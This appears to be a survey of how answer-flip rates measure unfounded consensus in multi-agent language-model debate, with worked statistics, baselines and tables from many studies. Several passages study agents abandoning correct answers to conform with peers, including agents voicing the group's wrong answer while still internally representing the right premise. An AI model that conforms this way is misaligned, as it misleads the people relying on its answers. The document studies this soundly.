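# Measuring unfounded consensus in groups of language models with answer-flip rates

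## When agreement among language models counts as evidence

In multi-agent debate, several language model instances, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The agents may run on the same model or different ones. Their answers usually converge over the rounds. To check whether this agreement is a sign that the group has found the correct answer, researchers count answer flips, the cases in which an agent's final answer differs from its first. Flips from correct to incorrect suggest that the exchange did harm, and flips from incorrect to correct suggest that it helped. With suitable controls, the two counts help researchers judge whether a group has reached unfounded consensus, which is agreement that comes from something other than reasons relevant to which answer is true.

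### The debate procedure

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) set out a form of debate that later experiments still follow. Each agent first answers the question alone, usually giving its reasoning. The program running the debate then shows each agent the other agents' responses and asks for an updated answer. This step repeats for one or more rounds; Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. At the end, a rule turns the last answers into a single group answer. Under a majority vote, the most common answer wins, and under a unanimity rule, the debate stops once every agent gives the same answer. *POIROT* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of agents, cites work by Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) in which the choice between voting and consensus substantially changed accuracy.

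Versions also differ in what the agents read. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of GPT-4o and showed them their peers' answers either alone or with the reasoning.

The case for the method rests partly on an everyday thought, which Du and colleagues also invoke: when separate lines of work reach the same result, confidence in the result goes up. Their own examples already complicate it. They report questions on which every agent began wrong and the group ended right, and they also show a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, on which the agents agreed on a wrong answer. They describe the agents as "agreeable". (Whether debate beats a plain vote among agents that never talked is a separate dispute.)

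### What another agent's agreement is worth

In one example, three agents answer a question with four options, and each is right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, 13.3% on each. All three choose the right option with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and all three choose the same wrong option with probability 3 × 0.133³, or about 0.007. When the three agree, they are therefore right in 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.007) of cases, or about 97%, compared with 60% for a single agent. The gain arises entirely because independent mistakes rarely coincide.

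The gain is smaller under other assumptions about mistakes. If one wrong option is so tempting that every mistaken agent picks it, all three agents choose it with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, and a unanimous answer is right only 77% of the time. If two of the agents repeat whatever the first one answers, the group is always unanimous and is right 60% of the time, as often as the one agent that worked on the question. The result is the same without any copying if the three agents give the same wrong answers to the same questions. An observer who sees three matching answers cannot tell which of these cases produced them.

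Language models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. Errors matched more often between more accurate models, even across companies and architectures, so using agents from different providers helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

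Numerical questions show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two models' average errors on an item correlate at 0.64 to 0.67 for Fermi estimates (order-of-magnitude guesses), using measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key would also produce such a correlation, but removing the 5.5% of items that an audit flagged changed the models' mean error per item by only 5.3%.

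The 33% baseline on Helm probably makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that raw agreement depends on the number of possible answers and on how strongly the wrong options attract models in general. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used a stricter baseline that preserves each model's own habits, such as gpt-4.1's tendency to avoid option D. From 46 questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, Ding examined those that both gpt-4.1 and a given Claude model got wrong. The two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong option as gpt-4.1 67% and 71% of the time, against an expected 31% and 38%. For the largest Claude model, the excess (50% against 27%) rested on 12 questions and was not statistically significant. All of these samples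 are small. Shared errors make a second vote less informative, though, whether they come from a tempting wrong option or from common training text.

Agents that run on the same model can repeat the same mistake. In the same work, Ding analysed sets of 50 answers per question from gpt-4.1. When at least 80% of the answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Experimenters often call such answers independent. Hao and colleagues explain that "independent" here means the agents did not communicate, so their answers may still be statistically dependent.

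Debate adds another source of dependence, because the agents read one another's answers. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate over repeated rounds and measured the effective number of independent voters. That number approached one, while agents that reconsidered the same questions without seeing any peer kept substantially more of their independence. An agent that copies a better peer may become more accurate, but the number of agents that agree then carries less information. *TRACE* (2026) turns this into a rule of thumb that an added agent is useful only to the extent that it reduces correlation within the group. The rule rests on a modelling assumption rather than a theorem.

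### Taking others as evidence and going along with them

Social psychologists have found a version of this problem in people. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) asked 123 students to match the lengths of lines in front of a group that unanimously announced wrong matches. People working alone err less than 1% of the time, but these students accepted the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of cases.

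That figure doesn't show why they did so. In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* distinguished two influences. Informational influence is accepting what another person reports as evidence about reality. Normative influence is conforming to what others expect, which can lead people to say things they don't believe. The two often occur together, so the experimenters varied the social pressure and counted the errors subjects still made in the group's direction. Subjects who sat face to face with three confederates made 7.08 such errors on average, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average behind partitions rose to 12.47, even though the prize rewarded correct answers.

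Deutsch and Gerard compared the 5.92 errors with those of people who judged alone (Asch's control group averaged well under one error each) and concluded that people also use others' judgements as information. The inference is reasonable but slightly weakened because some of the subjects behind partitions had not understood that their answers were anonymous.

The distinction also applies to language models, although agents don't face ridicule for dissenting. An agent can state the group's answer while its internal processing represents something else. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this with questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, such as Rome. Ni and Zou then examined the internal processing of the agents that gave in, at the moment of answering,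 and measured how often the original intermediate step (Spain) ranked among the model's top 100 candidate words. After they subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control, the difference was 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24 in three models and a negligible 0.03 in a fourth. They call this a represented premise, not a belief, but it shows that an agent can change its answer while still representing the premise behind the old one.

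Informational influence can also produce unfounded agreement. A peer's answer, even without an explanation, gives a model reason to change its own if the peer is often right and reached the answer independently. Four matching answers that all come from one agent supply roughly one such reason, and an agent that counts them as four overcounts its evidence even when normative influence plays no part. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, start from Deutsch and Gerard's distinction and then ask whether a model's answer improves when it follows its peers, which an experimenter can check with an answer key.

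### Wrong consensus and unfounded consensus

Wrong consensus is agreement on an incorrect answer. Whether consensus is unfounded depends on how the group came to agree, so a group can have either kind without the other. If agents all repeat the first answer listed in their prompts, their consensus is unfounded, though the answer will sometimes be right. Agents that reason correctly from a document that contains a misprint will agree on a false answer for good reasons.

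Writers on debate often merge the two. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses the term "wrong-consensus convergence" for agents that come to agree on a wrong answer through social reinforcement. But the accompanying count includes any group that began divided and ended unanimously wrong, so it does not distinguish social reinforcement from other possible causes.

To see the difficulty, suppose five agents are asked for the average speed of a car that drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns over the same road at 60 km/h. The trip takes two hours out and one hour back, so the correct answer is 120 / 3 = 40 km/h. Agents A and B answer 40. C and D take the midpoint of the two speeds and answer 45. E weights the speeds by the wrong hours and answers 50. A vote now would tie between 40 and 45, but after a round of debate all five agents agree.

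| Transition | The group ends on 40 | The group ends on 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct to correct | A, B | none |
| Correct to incorrect (harmful flip) | none | A, B |
| Incorrect to correct (beneficial flip) | C, D, E | none |
| Incorrect to incorrect | none | C, D, E |

The last row includes C and D, which keep the answer 45, and E, which switches from 50 to 45. E's score doesn't change, so a count based only on correctness will miss this wrong-to-wrong flip.

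Suppose all five agents settle on 40, the correct answer. Three different processes could produce the same record of three beneficial flips and no harmful ones. The first is correction, in which A wrote out the hours, and C, D and E checked the sum and found their error. Alternatively, each agent may have adopted the first answer in its prompt, which happened to be A's. If the list had begun with C and D, the whole group would then have settled on 45. Or perhaps the peers' answers had no effect, and C, D and E would have reached 40 on a second attempt anyway. Such chance changes are common enough to matter. On questions that had divided the group, Hao and colleagues found that 37% of answers changed when agents reconsidered without seeing their peers' answers.

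Flip counts measure correctness directly, using the answer key, but give only indirect evidence of the agents' grounds for their answers. To learn about those grounds, an experimenter has to change what the agents see and count again. If C, D and E reach 40 with their peers hidden, they did not need the peers to get there. If reversing the list sends the group to 45, its answer depended on position in the list. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports controls of this kind for a panel whose disagreement almost vanished within one round. Answering a second time and aligning with the displayed answer labels explained most of that drop, and the full debate added only a little. By the third round, every wrong decision by the panel was unanimous, so split votes no longer warned of errors.

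Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for such controls. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read their peers' responses, before they wrote any reasoning, and forced an answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the agent's later written answer for 65.4% of the answer changes in debate, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. Two other models showed the same difference, though it was weaker in one. Much of the reasoning that appears to lead an agent to its new answer therefore comes after the answer is settled. The change may still be well founded, because the agent had already read its peers' arguments, which Batra and colleagues found influenced answers more than the peers' answers alone did.

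## Flip rates and what random re-answering would produce

In the car question above, two of the five agents began with the correct answer, 40. If the whole group settles on 40, there are three beneficial flips, which is 60% of all five answers but 100% of the answers that could have improved. Researchers report both kinds of figure, which can give opposite impressions of the same debate. A flip count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many flips to expect from re-answering alone.

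### Shares, rates and the break-even condition

Suppose an experimenter records N agent-question pairs, each with an initial and a final answer. The initial answer is correct in R pairs and incorrect in W pairs. The N pairs include H harmful flips, B beneficial flips and X wrong-to-wrong flips.

| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful flip share | H / N | Accuracy lost through harmful flips |
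| Beneficial flip share | B / N | Accuracy gained through beneficial flips |
| Harmful flip rate, h | H / R | How often an initially correct agent ends up wrong |
| Beneficial flip rate, b | B / W | How often an initially incorrect agent ends up right |
| Correct share of changed answers | B / (H + B + X) | How often a changed answer is correct |

The change in accuracy is the beneficial share minus the harmful share. With initial accuracy a = R / N, the same quantity in terms of the rates is:

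change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives this equation for any step in which a model revises an existing answer. It is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever caused the flips. Accuracy rises when b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), and debate leaves accuracy unchanged when the two are equal.

The break-even ratio rises with initial accuracy, from 1 at 50% to 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A harmful rate of 5% and a beneficial rate of 30% would raise accuracy by 3.75 percentage points in a group that starts at 75%, but lower it by 3.25 points in a group that starts at 95%. Reitich also notes that at 95%, even a beneficial rate of 100% can't offset a harmful rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

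One of Reitich's experiments shows that flip rates can be misleading on their own. Llama 3.2 first solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again after reading a worked solution by Mistral. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers (39.5%) and replaced 114 of its 419 correct answers with wrong ones (27.2%). Although the beneficial flip rate was higher, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of 173 correct ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Flip rates depend on the pairing and the set of problems, so an experimenter can't assume that a model's rate will hold in another setting.

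An experimenter can also apply the formulas to the group's majority answer, using one pair per question. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, give an example with three copies of GLM-4.6 and 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate overturned 6 of 152 correct majorities (3.9%) and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones (10.4%). The beneficial rate was about 2.6 times the harmful rate, but it had to be 152/48, or about 3.2 times, to keep accuracy unchanged, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. A difference of one question is no evidence that debate does harm, but it shows why a report should give the four counts as well as the percentages, and say whether they refer to agents or to majorities.

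Accuracy before and after a debate does not show how many answers flipped in each direction. Reitich uses a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 got 191 of 200 grade-school maths problems right at first and 183 after reviewing its own work. Harmful flips must have outnumbered beneficial ones by eight. But the model could have corrected none of its nine initial errors and lost eight correct answers, or corrected all nine and lost 17, so the beneficial flip rate could be anywhere between 0% and 100%.

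The last measure in the table ignores unchanged answers. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) uses it for judgements about whether a source supports a text, comparing a single reference agent's label with the label from a debating panel. Where the two labels differed, the panel was right in 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of cases on three datasets. If only two labels are possible, one of them must be right whenever they differ, so 50% is the break-even point. In further comparisons that changed only the reference model, several of the differences between panel and reference changed sign. A flip count therefore needs an initial answer from the same model that takes part in the debate.

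The identity extends to systems that reopen only some answers. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a model revises an answer only when a confidence signal crosses a threshold. The beneficial term is multiplied by the fraction of wrong answers the signal reopens, and the harmful term by the fraction of correct answers it reopens. With the Llama 3.2 figures above, revision would produce a net gain only if the signal reopened wrong answers at more than 114/32, or about 3.6, times the rate at which it reopened correct ones. This assumes that the reopened answers flip at the same rates as the rest.

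### The random re-answering baseline

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same agent can be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose an agent answers a given question correctly with probability p, and its second answer is a fresh draw with the same probability. A harmful flip (right to wrong) and a beneficial flip (wrong to right) then each have probability p(1 − p). Over a whole benchmark, the expected share of each kind of flip is the average of p(1 − p) across the questions.

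The expected rates differ because they divide the same average, m, by different quantities. Taking each rate as a ratio of expected counts, the harmful rate is m/a and the beneficial rate is m/(1 − a). The beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate is therefore a/(1 − a), which matches the break-even condition.

For example, suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right.

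| Type of question | Questions | Expected correct at first | Expected harmful flips | Expected beneficial flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Always wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 5 | 5 |

The harmful rate is 5/70, or 7.1%, and the beneficial rate is 5/30, or 16.7%, even though the agent has not deliberated and its accuracy is 70% both times. A beneficial rate above the harmful rate therefore does not by itself show that deliberation helped. Random re-answering produces the same pattern whenever initial accuracy is above 50% and the agent's answers vary at all.

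The cause is a form of regression to the mean. Of the 30 initially wrong answers, 10 are on questions that the agent could easily have got right, and about half of those are right on a second draw. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a related pattern in item-by-item comparisons within the Llama and Qwen model families. Accuracy mostly rose on questions where it was initially low and fell on those where it was initially high. Regression did not account for all of these changes, since there were more reliable improvements than an empirical chance baseline predicted, and the losses fell in different subjects for the two families.

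Accuracy alone does not determine how many flips to expect. The average of p(1 − p) equals a(1 − a) minus the variance of p across questions, which in the example is 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05. An agent with a 70% chance of being correct on every question would also score 70%, but its variance would be zero. It would be expected to flip from correct to incorrect on 21% of questions and from incorrect to correct on another 21%, giving a harmful rate of 30% and a beneficial rate of 70%. An agent that always repeats its answers would have no flips, whatever its accuracy. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the baseline from repeated answers. Two independent answers per question are enough if there are many questions. The average of p(1 − p) is then estimated by half the proportion of questions that received one correct and one incorrect answer.

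Chance also affects the share of changed answers that end up correct. Suppose the agent's mistakes on the 20 even-chance questions split equally between two wrong options, while on the always-wrong questions it repeats the same mistake. On average, it will then make 2.5 wrong-to-wrong flips in addition to five right-to-wrong and five wrong-to-right flips. Only 5 of the 12.5 changed answers, or 40%, end up correct, although accuracy hasn't changed. The 50% benchmark, which is right when there are only two labels, is therefore too high here.

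Real re-answering is rarely an independent draw with the same chance of being right. An agent that sees its earlier answer may stick to it, which lowers both flip rates, and a request to reconsider may change its chance of being right from p to p′. If the two draws are still independent, the expected harmful share is the average of p(1 − p′) and the expected beneficial share is the average of (1 − p)p′. The beneficial share minus the harmful share is then the average change in p. Experimenters can measure these effects with a control like Hao and colleagues', in which agents reconsider without peers.

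*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) used an early version of the control. A model went back to a step in its reasoning and continued from there, while a baseline restarted from a randomly chosen step to check that improvements did not come from resampling alone. The paper also reported results separately for originally correct and incorrect answers. On a word-sorting task, 11.11% of correct answers became incorrect and 23.53% of incorrect ones became correct. Because only 15% of the original answers were correct, these rates imply an accuracy gain of about 18 percentage points. If 80% had been correct, the same rates would imply a loss of about 4 points.

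Chance flips cancel on average, so a rise in accuracy larger than sampling error is evidence that the models did more than redraw their answers at random. They may still have improved only by attempting the problem a second time, without any help from peers. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because it could come from random redrawing or from real corrections offset by real errors.

### A model in which debate leaves expected belief unchanged

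Agents in a debate read one another's answers before they re-answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) present a mathematical model in which reading those answers doesn't raise expected accuracy either.

Each agent in the model has a positive weight for every possible answer. To respond, it draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probabilities that sum to one) with those weights as its parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. On average, it gives each answer in proportion to its weight. An agent with weight 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the only alternative is right 60% of the time, and Choi and colleagues call this 60% its belief in the correct answer. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent it can see, including itself, that gave that answer.

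The theorem also requires that the average belief in the correct answer among the agents that an agent sees equal that agent's own belief. The agent's expected belief after the next round then equals its present belief. A sequence with this property is a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

To prove this, let S be the agent's total weight, p its belief in the correct answer and n the number of agents it sees. If C of them answer correctly, its new belief is (Sp + C)/(S + n). Each agent answers correctly with a probability equal to its belief in the correct answer, so the expected value of C is the sum of those beliefs, which equals np under the condition. The agent's expected new belief is therefore (Sp + np)/(S + n) = p.

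Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on the wrong one. Their belief in the correct answer rises from 60% to 80% if all five answer correctly and falls to 30% if none does, but the expected belief is still exactly 60%. Expected accuracy is therefore the same in every round, so the expected numbers of harmful and beneficial flips are equal and the flip rates are at the break-even ratio. Random re-answering produces the same result, so the two flip counts can't be used to distinguish this debate from one in which agents redraw their answers blindly.

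Choi and colleagues show that the condition holds for identical agents that all see one another, for agents that see only their own answers, and for separate groups of identical agents that all see one another within their group. It can fail when agents see only some of the others. In their example, three agents are connected in a line, each with weight 1 out of 2 on the correct answer, and only the first answers correctly. After one update, their beliefs in the correct answer are 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent sees all three, but their average belief is 38.3%, while its own is 40%.

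The condition also fails for individual agents when their abilities differ. But if all the agents see one another and have the same total weight, their combined belief is still a martingale. For example, if two agents each have total weight 5 and hold beliefs of 80% and 40%, their expected beliefs after one round are 74.3% and 45.7%, which still average 60%. The weaker agent's expected gain of 5.7 points equals the stronger agent's expected loss, so an experimenter who counted flips for the weaker agent alone would credit debate with a gain that the group did not make.

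The theorem concerns each agent's belief, but the accuracy of a majority vote can change even when that belief does not. In the five-agent example, a vote is right 68.3% of the time on the initial answers and 66.7% of the time after one round of the model's debate. Accuracy falls because the same chance results from the first round now influence all the agents, so they outvote one another's mistakes less often. Choi and colleagues conclude from the theorem and from accuracy comparisons that voting accounts for essentially all of the benefit of debate.

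Choi and colleagues tested the model on real agents by tracking the mean accuracy of five agents over five rounds on seven benchmarks. They described the curves as "essentially flat". Most are, but on a formal logic test the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. Flat averages are also fairly weak support for the model, because upward drift on some questions can cancel downward drift on others. In a more direct test on the formal logic benchmark, they ran the next round five times from the same point, and its average accuracy stayed within about 2.3 percentage points of the previous round's. That test used partial contact, where the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

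The model also doesn't account for how fully agents in real debates come to agree. Its update resembles a Pólya urn, where a ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The proportion of each colour settles at a random value that is almost never 0 or 1, so agents that followed the model would keep disagreeing some of the time. The panel in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, however, lost nearly all its disagreement in one round. The model may therefore be wrong about how agents come to agree, even if it is right about the lack of an average gain.

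### What moves belief towards or away from the truth

Choi and colleagues' update does not depend on what an agent argues. It counts each answer once, whether the answer comes from a sound calculation or a guess. If agents can recognise correct arguments, correct answers will carry more weight and expected belief will no longer stay constant. In the five-agent example, doubling the weight of correct answers raises expected belief from 60% to 68.3% after one round. Doubling the weight of incorrect answers instead, as might happen when the wrong argument is more persuasive, lowers it to 51.3%.

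Several later models add an advantage of this sort. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the agent's confidence and proves that belief in the correct answer drifts upward if confidence is positively correlated with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, an extra change to an agent's weights after it reads the debate, and proves an upward drift if the critique favours the correct answer strongly enough. Experiments are needed to test whether agents meet these conditions.

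Choi and colleagues tested a version that used the answer key to make agents keep a correct answer once they gave it. This raised accuracy sharply, but the rule prevents harmful flips by design and would help even if the agents never communicated. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try will be right 87.5% of the time after three tries if it keeps its first correct answer.

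A result by Hu and colleagues (2025) appears to contradict the theorem. It concerns a "correct seed", a response that fits the true idea behind a question better than it fits any other idea. If a round contains such a response, expected correctness in the next round is higher than it would be without one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two results by treating them as different regimes, one neutral and one corrective.

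That part of Hu and colleagues' result is compatible with neutrality, though. In the five-agent example, belief is 40% after a round with one correct answer and 30% after a round with none. A correct answer helps in this model too, but wrong answers lower belief, and the average stays at 60%. Hu and colleagues also claim that debate beats the initial majority vote, which requires further assumptions about how agents infer the idea behind a question.

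In Yoa and colleagues' own system, a leader answers alone and consults one peer at a time when it is uncertain. They prove that the martingale condition generally fails for the leader, which removes the guarantee of neutrality but doesn't determine which way belief will move. To guarantee a gain, they assume that the peers supply a correct seed often enough, that seeing one raises the leader's accuracy by some minimum amount, and that consultation does no harm on average when no seed appears.

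The theorem also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that stories have no such list and that a judge scores their quality on a continuous scale, so neither the counts nor the theorem's result applies directly to them. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping similar texts and counting the texts in each group, but this would measure how common a kind of text is rather than its quality.

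### Similar agents and the majority view

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, offer a different theory that explains convergence better. They suppose that an agent reads the question and its peers' responses, infers an underlying concept (the idea the question is about), and answers from that concept. Once the concept and the model are fixed, the wording of the question and the responses has no further effect on the answer. The plausibility of each concept is then its initial plausibility multiplied by how well it fits the question and how well it fits each peer's response.

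Repeated answers have a large effect because the agent multiplies the evidence from each one. Suppose the question and the agent's prior favour the right concept over a wrong one by 20 to 1, and each peer's response fits the wrong concept twice as well as the right one. After five such responses, the odds are 32 to 20 in favour of the wrong concept. After ten, they are about 51 to 1, even if all ten responses are copies of a single mistake.

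Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. If all agents are identical, the probability that the most plausible concept changes between rounds approaches zero as the number of agents grows without limit. As the number of similar responses grows without limit, the concept they share comes to determine the next answer, and the question and any dissenting responses no longer affect it. Finally, the more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected final accuracy. A misconception here is a wrong concept that, according to a model, explains more than half of a certain kind of question better than the true one does.

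The first two results concern the limit of many agents, while most debates have three to five. The proof of the first shows that identical agents infer the same concept within a round, which is unsurprising since they read the same text, but it does little to explain why the concept should stay fixed between rounds. The second proof is more convincing, but it treats the similar responses as copies of one message.

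Estornell and Liu showed models 11 responses and varied how many gave a chosen answer. GPT-3.5, two Llama models and Mistral all became more likely to give that answer as more of the responses contained it. This fits Estornell and Liu's theory, but Choi and colleagues' simple counting would also predict it. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* makes a more specific prediction, borrowed from physical models of social behaviour, that a group should develop a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. That threshold depends on the models' initial bias and the noise in their answers.

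Agents that copy the majority can produce flip rates that look like successful deliberation. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions, and all adopt the initial majority answer after one round, the harmful rate is 17.9% and the beneficial rate is 47.5%. The beneficial rate is about 2.7 times the harmful rate, well above the break-even ratio of 1.5, and the average agent's accuracy rises from 60% to 68.3%. But a vote on the initial answers was already right 68.3% of the time, so the group's answer is no better than before. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a shared misconception, the same copying lowers the average agent's accuracy to 31.7%.

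## Flips counted in ordinary debates

The most direct evidence on flips comes from debates that researchers run without intervening. Reported flip rates vary widely, partly because the debates differ and partly because researchers divide their counts by different totals.

### Groups of mixed ability

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, built groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups used one model three times, while others mixed models of very different ability. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. Each group answered 100 questions from each of MMLU, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and GSM8K (grade-school maths), and debated for two rounds. The experimenters repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives majority-vote accuracy before and after debate for six of the ten groups.

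| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
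| One of each model | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Accuracy fell in all ten groups on CommonsenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Most of the scores have standard errors of one to four points, so a change of 0.8 points is weak evidence by itself. The ten declines on CommonsenseQA are stronger evidence together, although they aren't independent because the groups share three models.

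Wynn and colleagues stress that weaker agents can lower a group's accuracy. In their figures, much of the loss comes from the vote, before any agent has read a peer's answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% alone on MMLU, but a vote with two Mistral agents scored 65.8%. Debate then lowered the score to 58.8%.

They also sorted the agents' answers into the four kinds of transition and plotted them as bars, without printing the counts. Agents that changed their answers moved from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse, and these harmful flips were more common in the second round than in the first. A correct agent was most likely to flip when no other agent shared its answer.

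To test whether agents changed their answers to please their peers, Wynn and colleagues rewrote the prompt to promise a payoff of one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, and to tell each agent to maximise its total. The idea came from survey research, in which people's political loyalties distort their factual answers less when they are paid to be right. The new prompt did not significantly reduce harmful flips, and in many cases they became more frequent. This is only weak evidence against the idea that agents flip to please their peers. A model that treats its peers' answers as evidence would follow them under either prompt, because it would expect the answer they support to earn the payoff.

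Accuracy can fall or rise during a debate. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B's accuracy on difficult maths problems fell from 27.7% to 18.3%, then recovered to 20.7%. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026) with three agents and 50 GPQA questions, accuracy and unanimity both rose until about the fourth round. Batra and colleagues ran three-round debates between three copies of the same model. Debate beat the initial majority vote by about one percentage point for two models, and the gain for a third was smaller and statistically inconclusive.

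### Shares and rates in the HCP-MAD table

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, report a full set of transitions for 1,474 MMLU questions. They compare their debate system, HCP-MAD, with standard debate (three agents and two rounds) and with an independent vote among three samples from one model. Their table gives each transition as a share of the total, and the last three rows below are calculated from those shares.

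| | Standard debate | Independent vote | HCP-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed correct | 66.81% | 76.42% | 79.92% |
| Correct to incorrect | 14.85% | 1.75% | 1.13% |
| Incorrect to correct | 6.11% | 3.93% | 6.38% |
| Stayed incorrect | 12.23% | 17.90% | 12.57% |
| Harmful flip rate | 18.2% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Beneficial flip rate | 33.3% | 18.0% | 33.7% |
| Accuracy before and after | 81.66% → 72.92% | 78.17% → 80.35% | 81.05% → 86.30% |

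Standard debate corrected a third of the wrong answers and spoiled less than a fifth of the correct ones, yet accuracy fell by 8.7 points. The beneficial rate was only 1.8 times the harmful rate, and breaking even required a ratio of about 4.5. Of all answers, 14.85% flipped from correct to wrong and 6.11% flipped from wrong to correct. Without a stated denominator, "18% harmful flips" and "15% harmful flips" could describe the same debate.

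The rates are still useful for comparing the two debate systems. HCP-MAD corrected almost exactly the same fraction of wrong answers as standard debate, so its advantage came almost entirely from preserving correct answers.

The column for standard debate is more useful as a worked example than as an estimate of how much harm debate does. Liu and colleagues don't say which model produced it, or whether it counts individual agents or majority answers. Its final accuracy of 72.9% is also below every score they report elsewhere for standard debate on MMLU (77.95% to 88.13%).

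### Debates that stop when the agents agree

HCP-MAD starts with two agents that run on different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B in the main experiments. If their separate answers match, the system accepts that answer without debate. If not, the agents debate for up to four rounds, with instructions to change an answer only after finding a specific error in their own reasoning. If they still disagree, five more agents vote.

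The two agents agreed immediately on 80.12% of the MMLU questions, and they were right on 92.16% of those. The debate ended once they agreed, so none of these answers could flip. This kept the correct answers, but also the shared mistakes, which occurred on about 6% of all the questions in the benchmark.

A flip rate that includes all these questions is a poor measure of what happens once a debate starts. Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. Excluding the questions settled by immediate agreement leaves only split questions, with about 7.2% of the benchmark counted as initially correct and 12.7% as initially incorrect. On these questions, the harmful flip rate was about 16% and the beneficial rate about 50%, compared with 1.4% and 33.7% over the whole benchmark.

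This calculation assumes that the accuracy figures for each stage and the transition table describe the same run, which is likely because both give a final accuracy of 86.30%. It doesn't show how Liu and colleagues scored the starting point when one agent was right and the other wrong. Some of the flips come from the five extra voters, whose vote replaced the pair's answer without either agent changing its own.

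Liu and colleagues also tested making pairs keep debating after they agreed. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 86.30% to 86.36%. On GPQA it fell from 54.04% to 51.52%, a difference of five questions out of 198. The extra debate made little net difference, although harmful and beneficial flips could have cancelled out.

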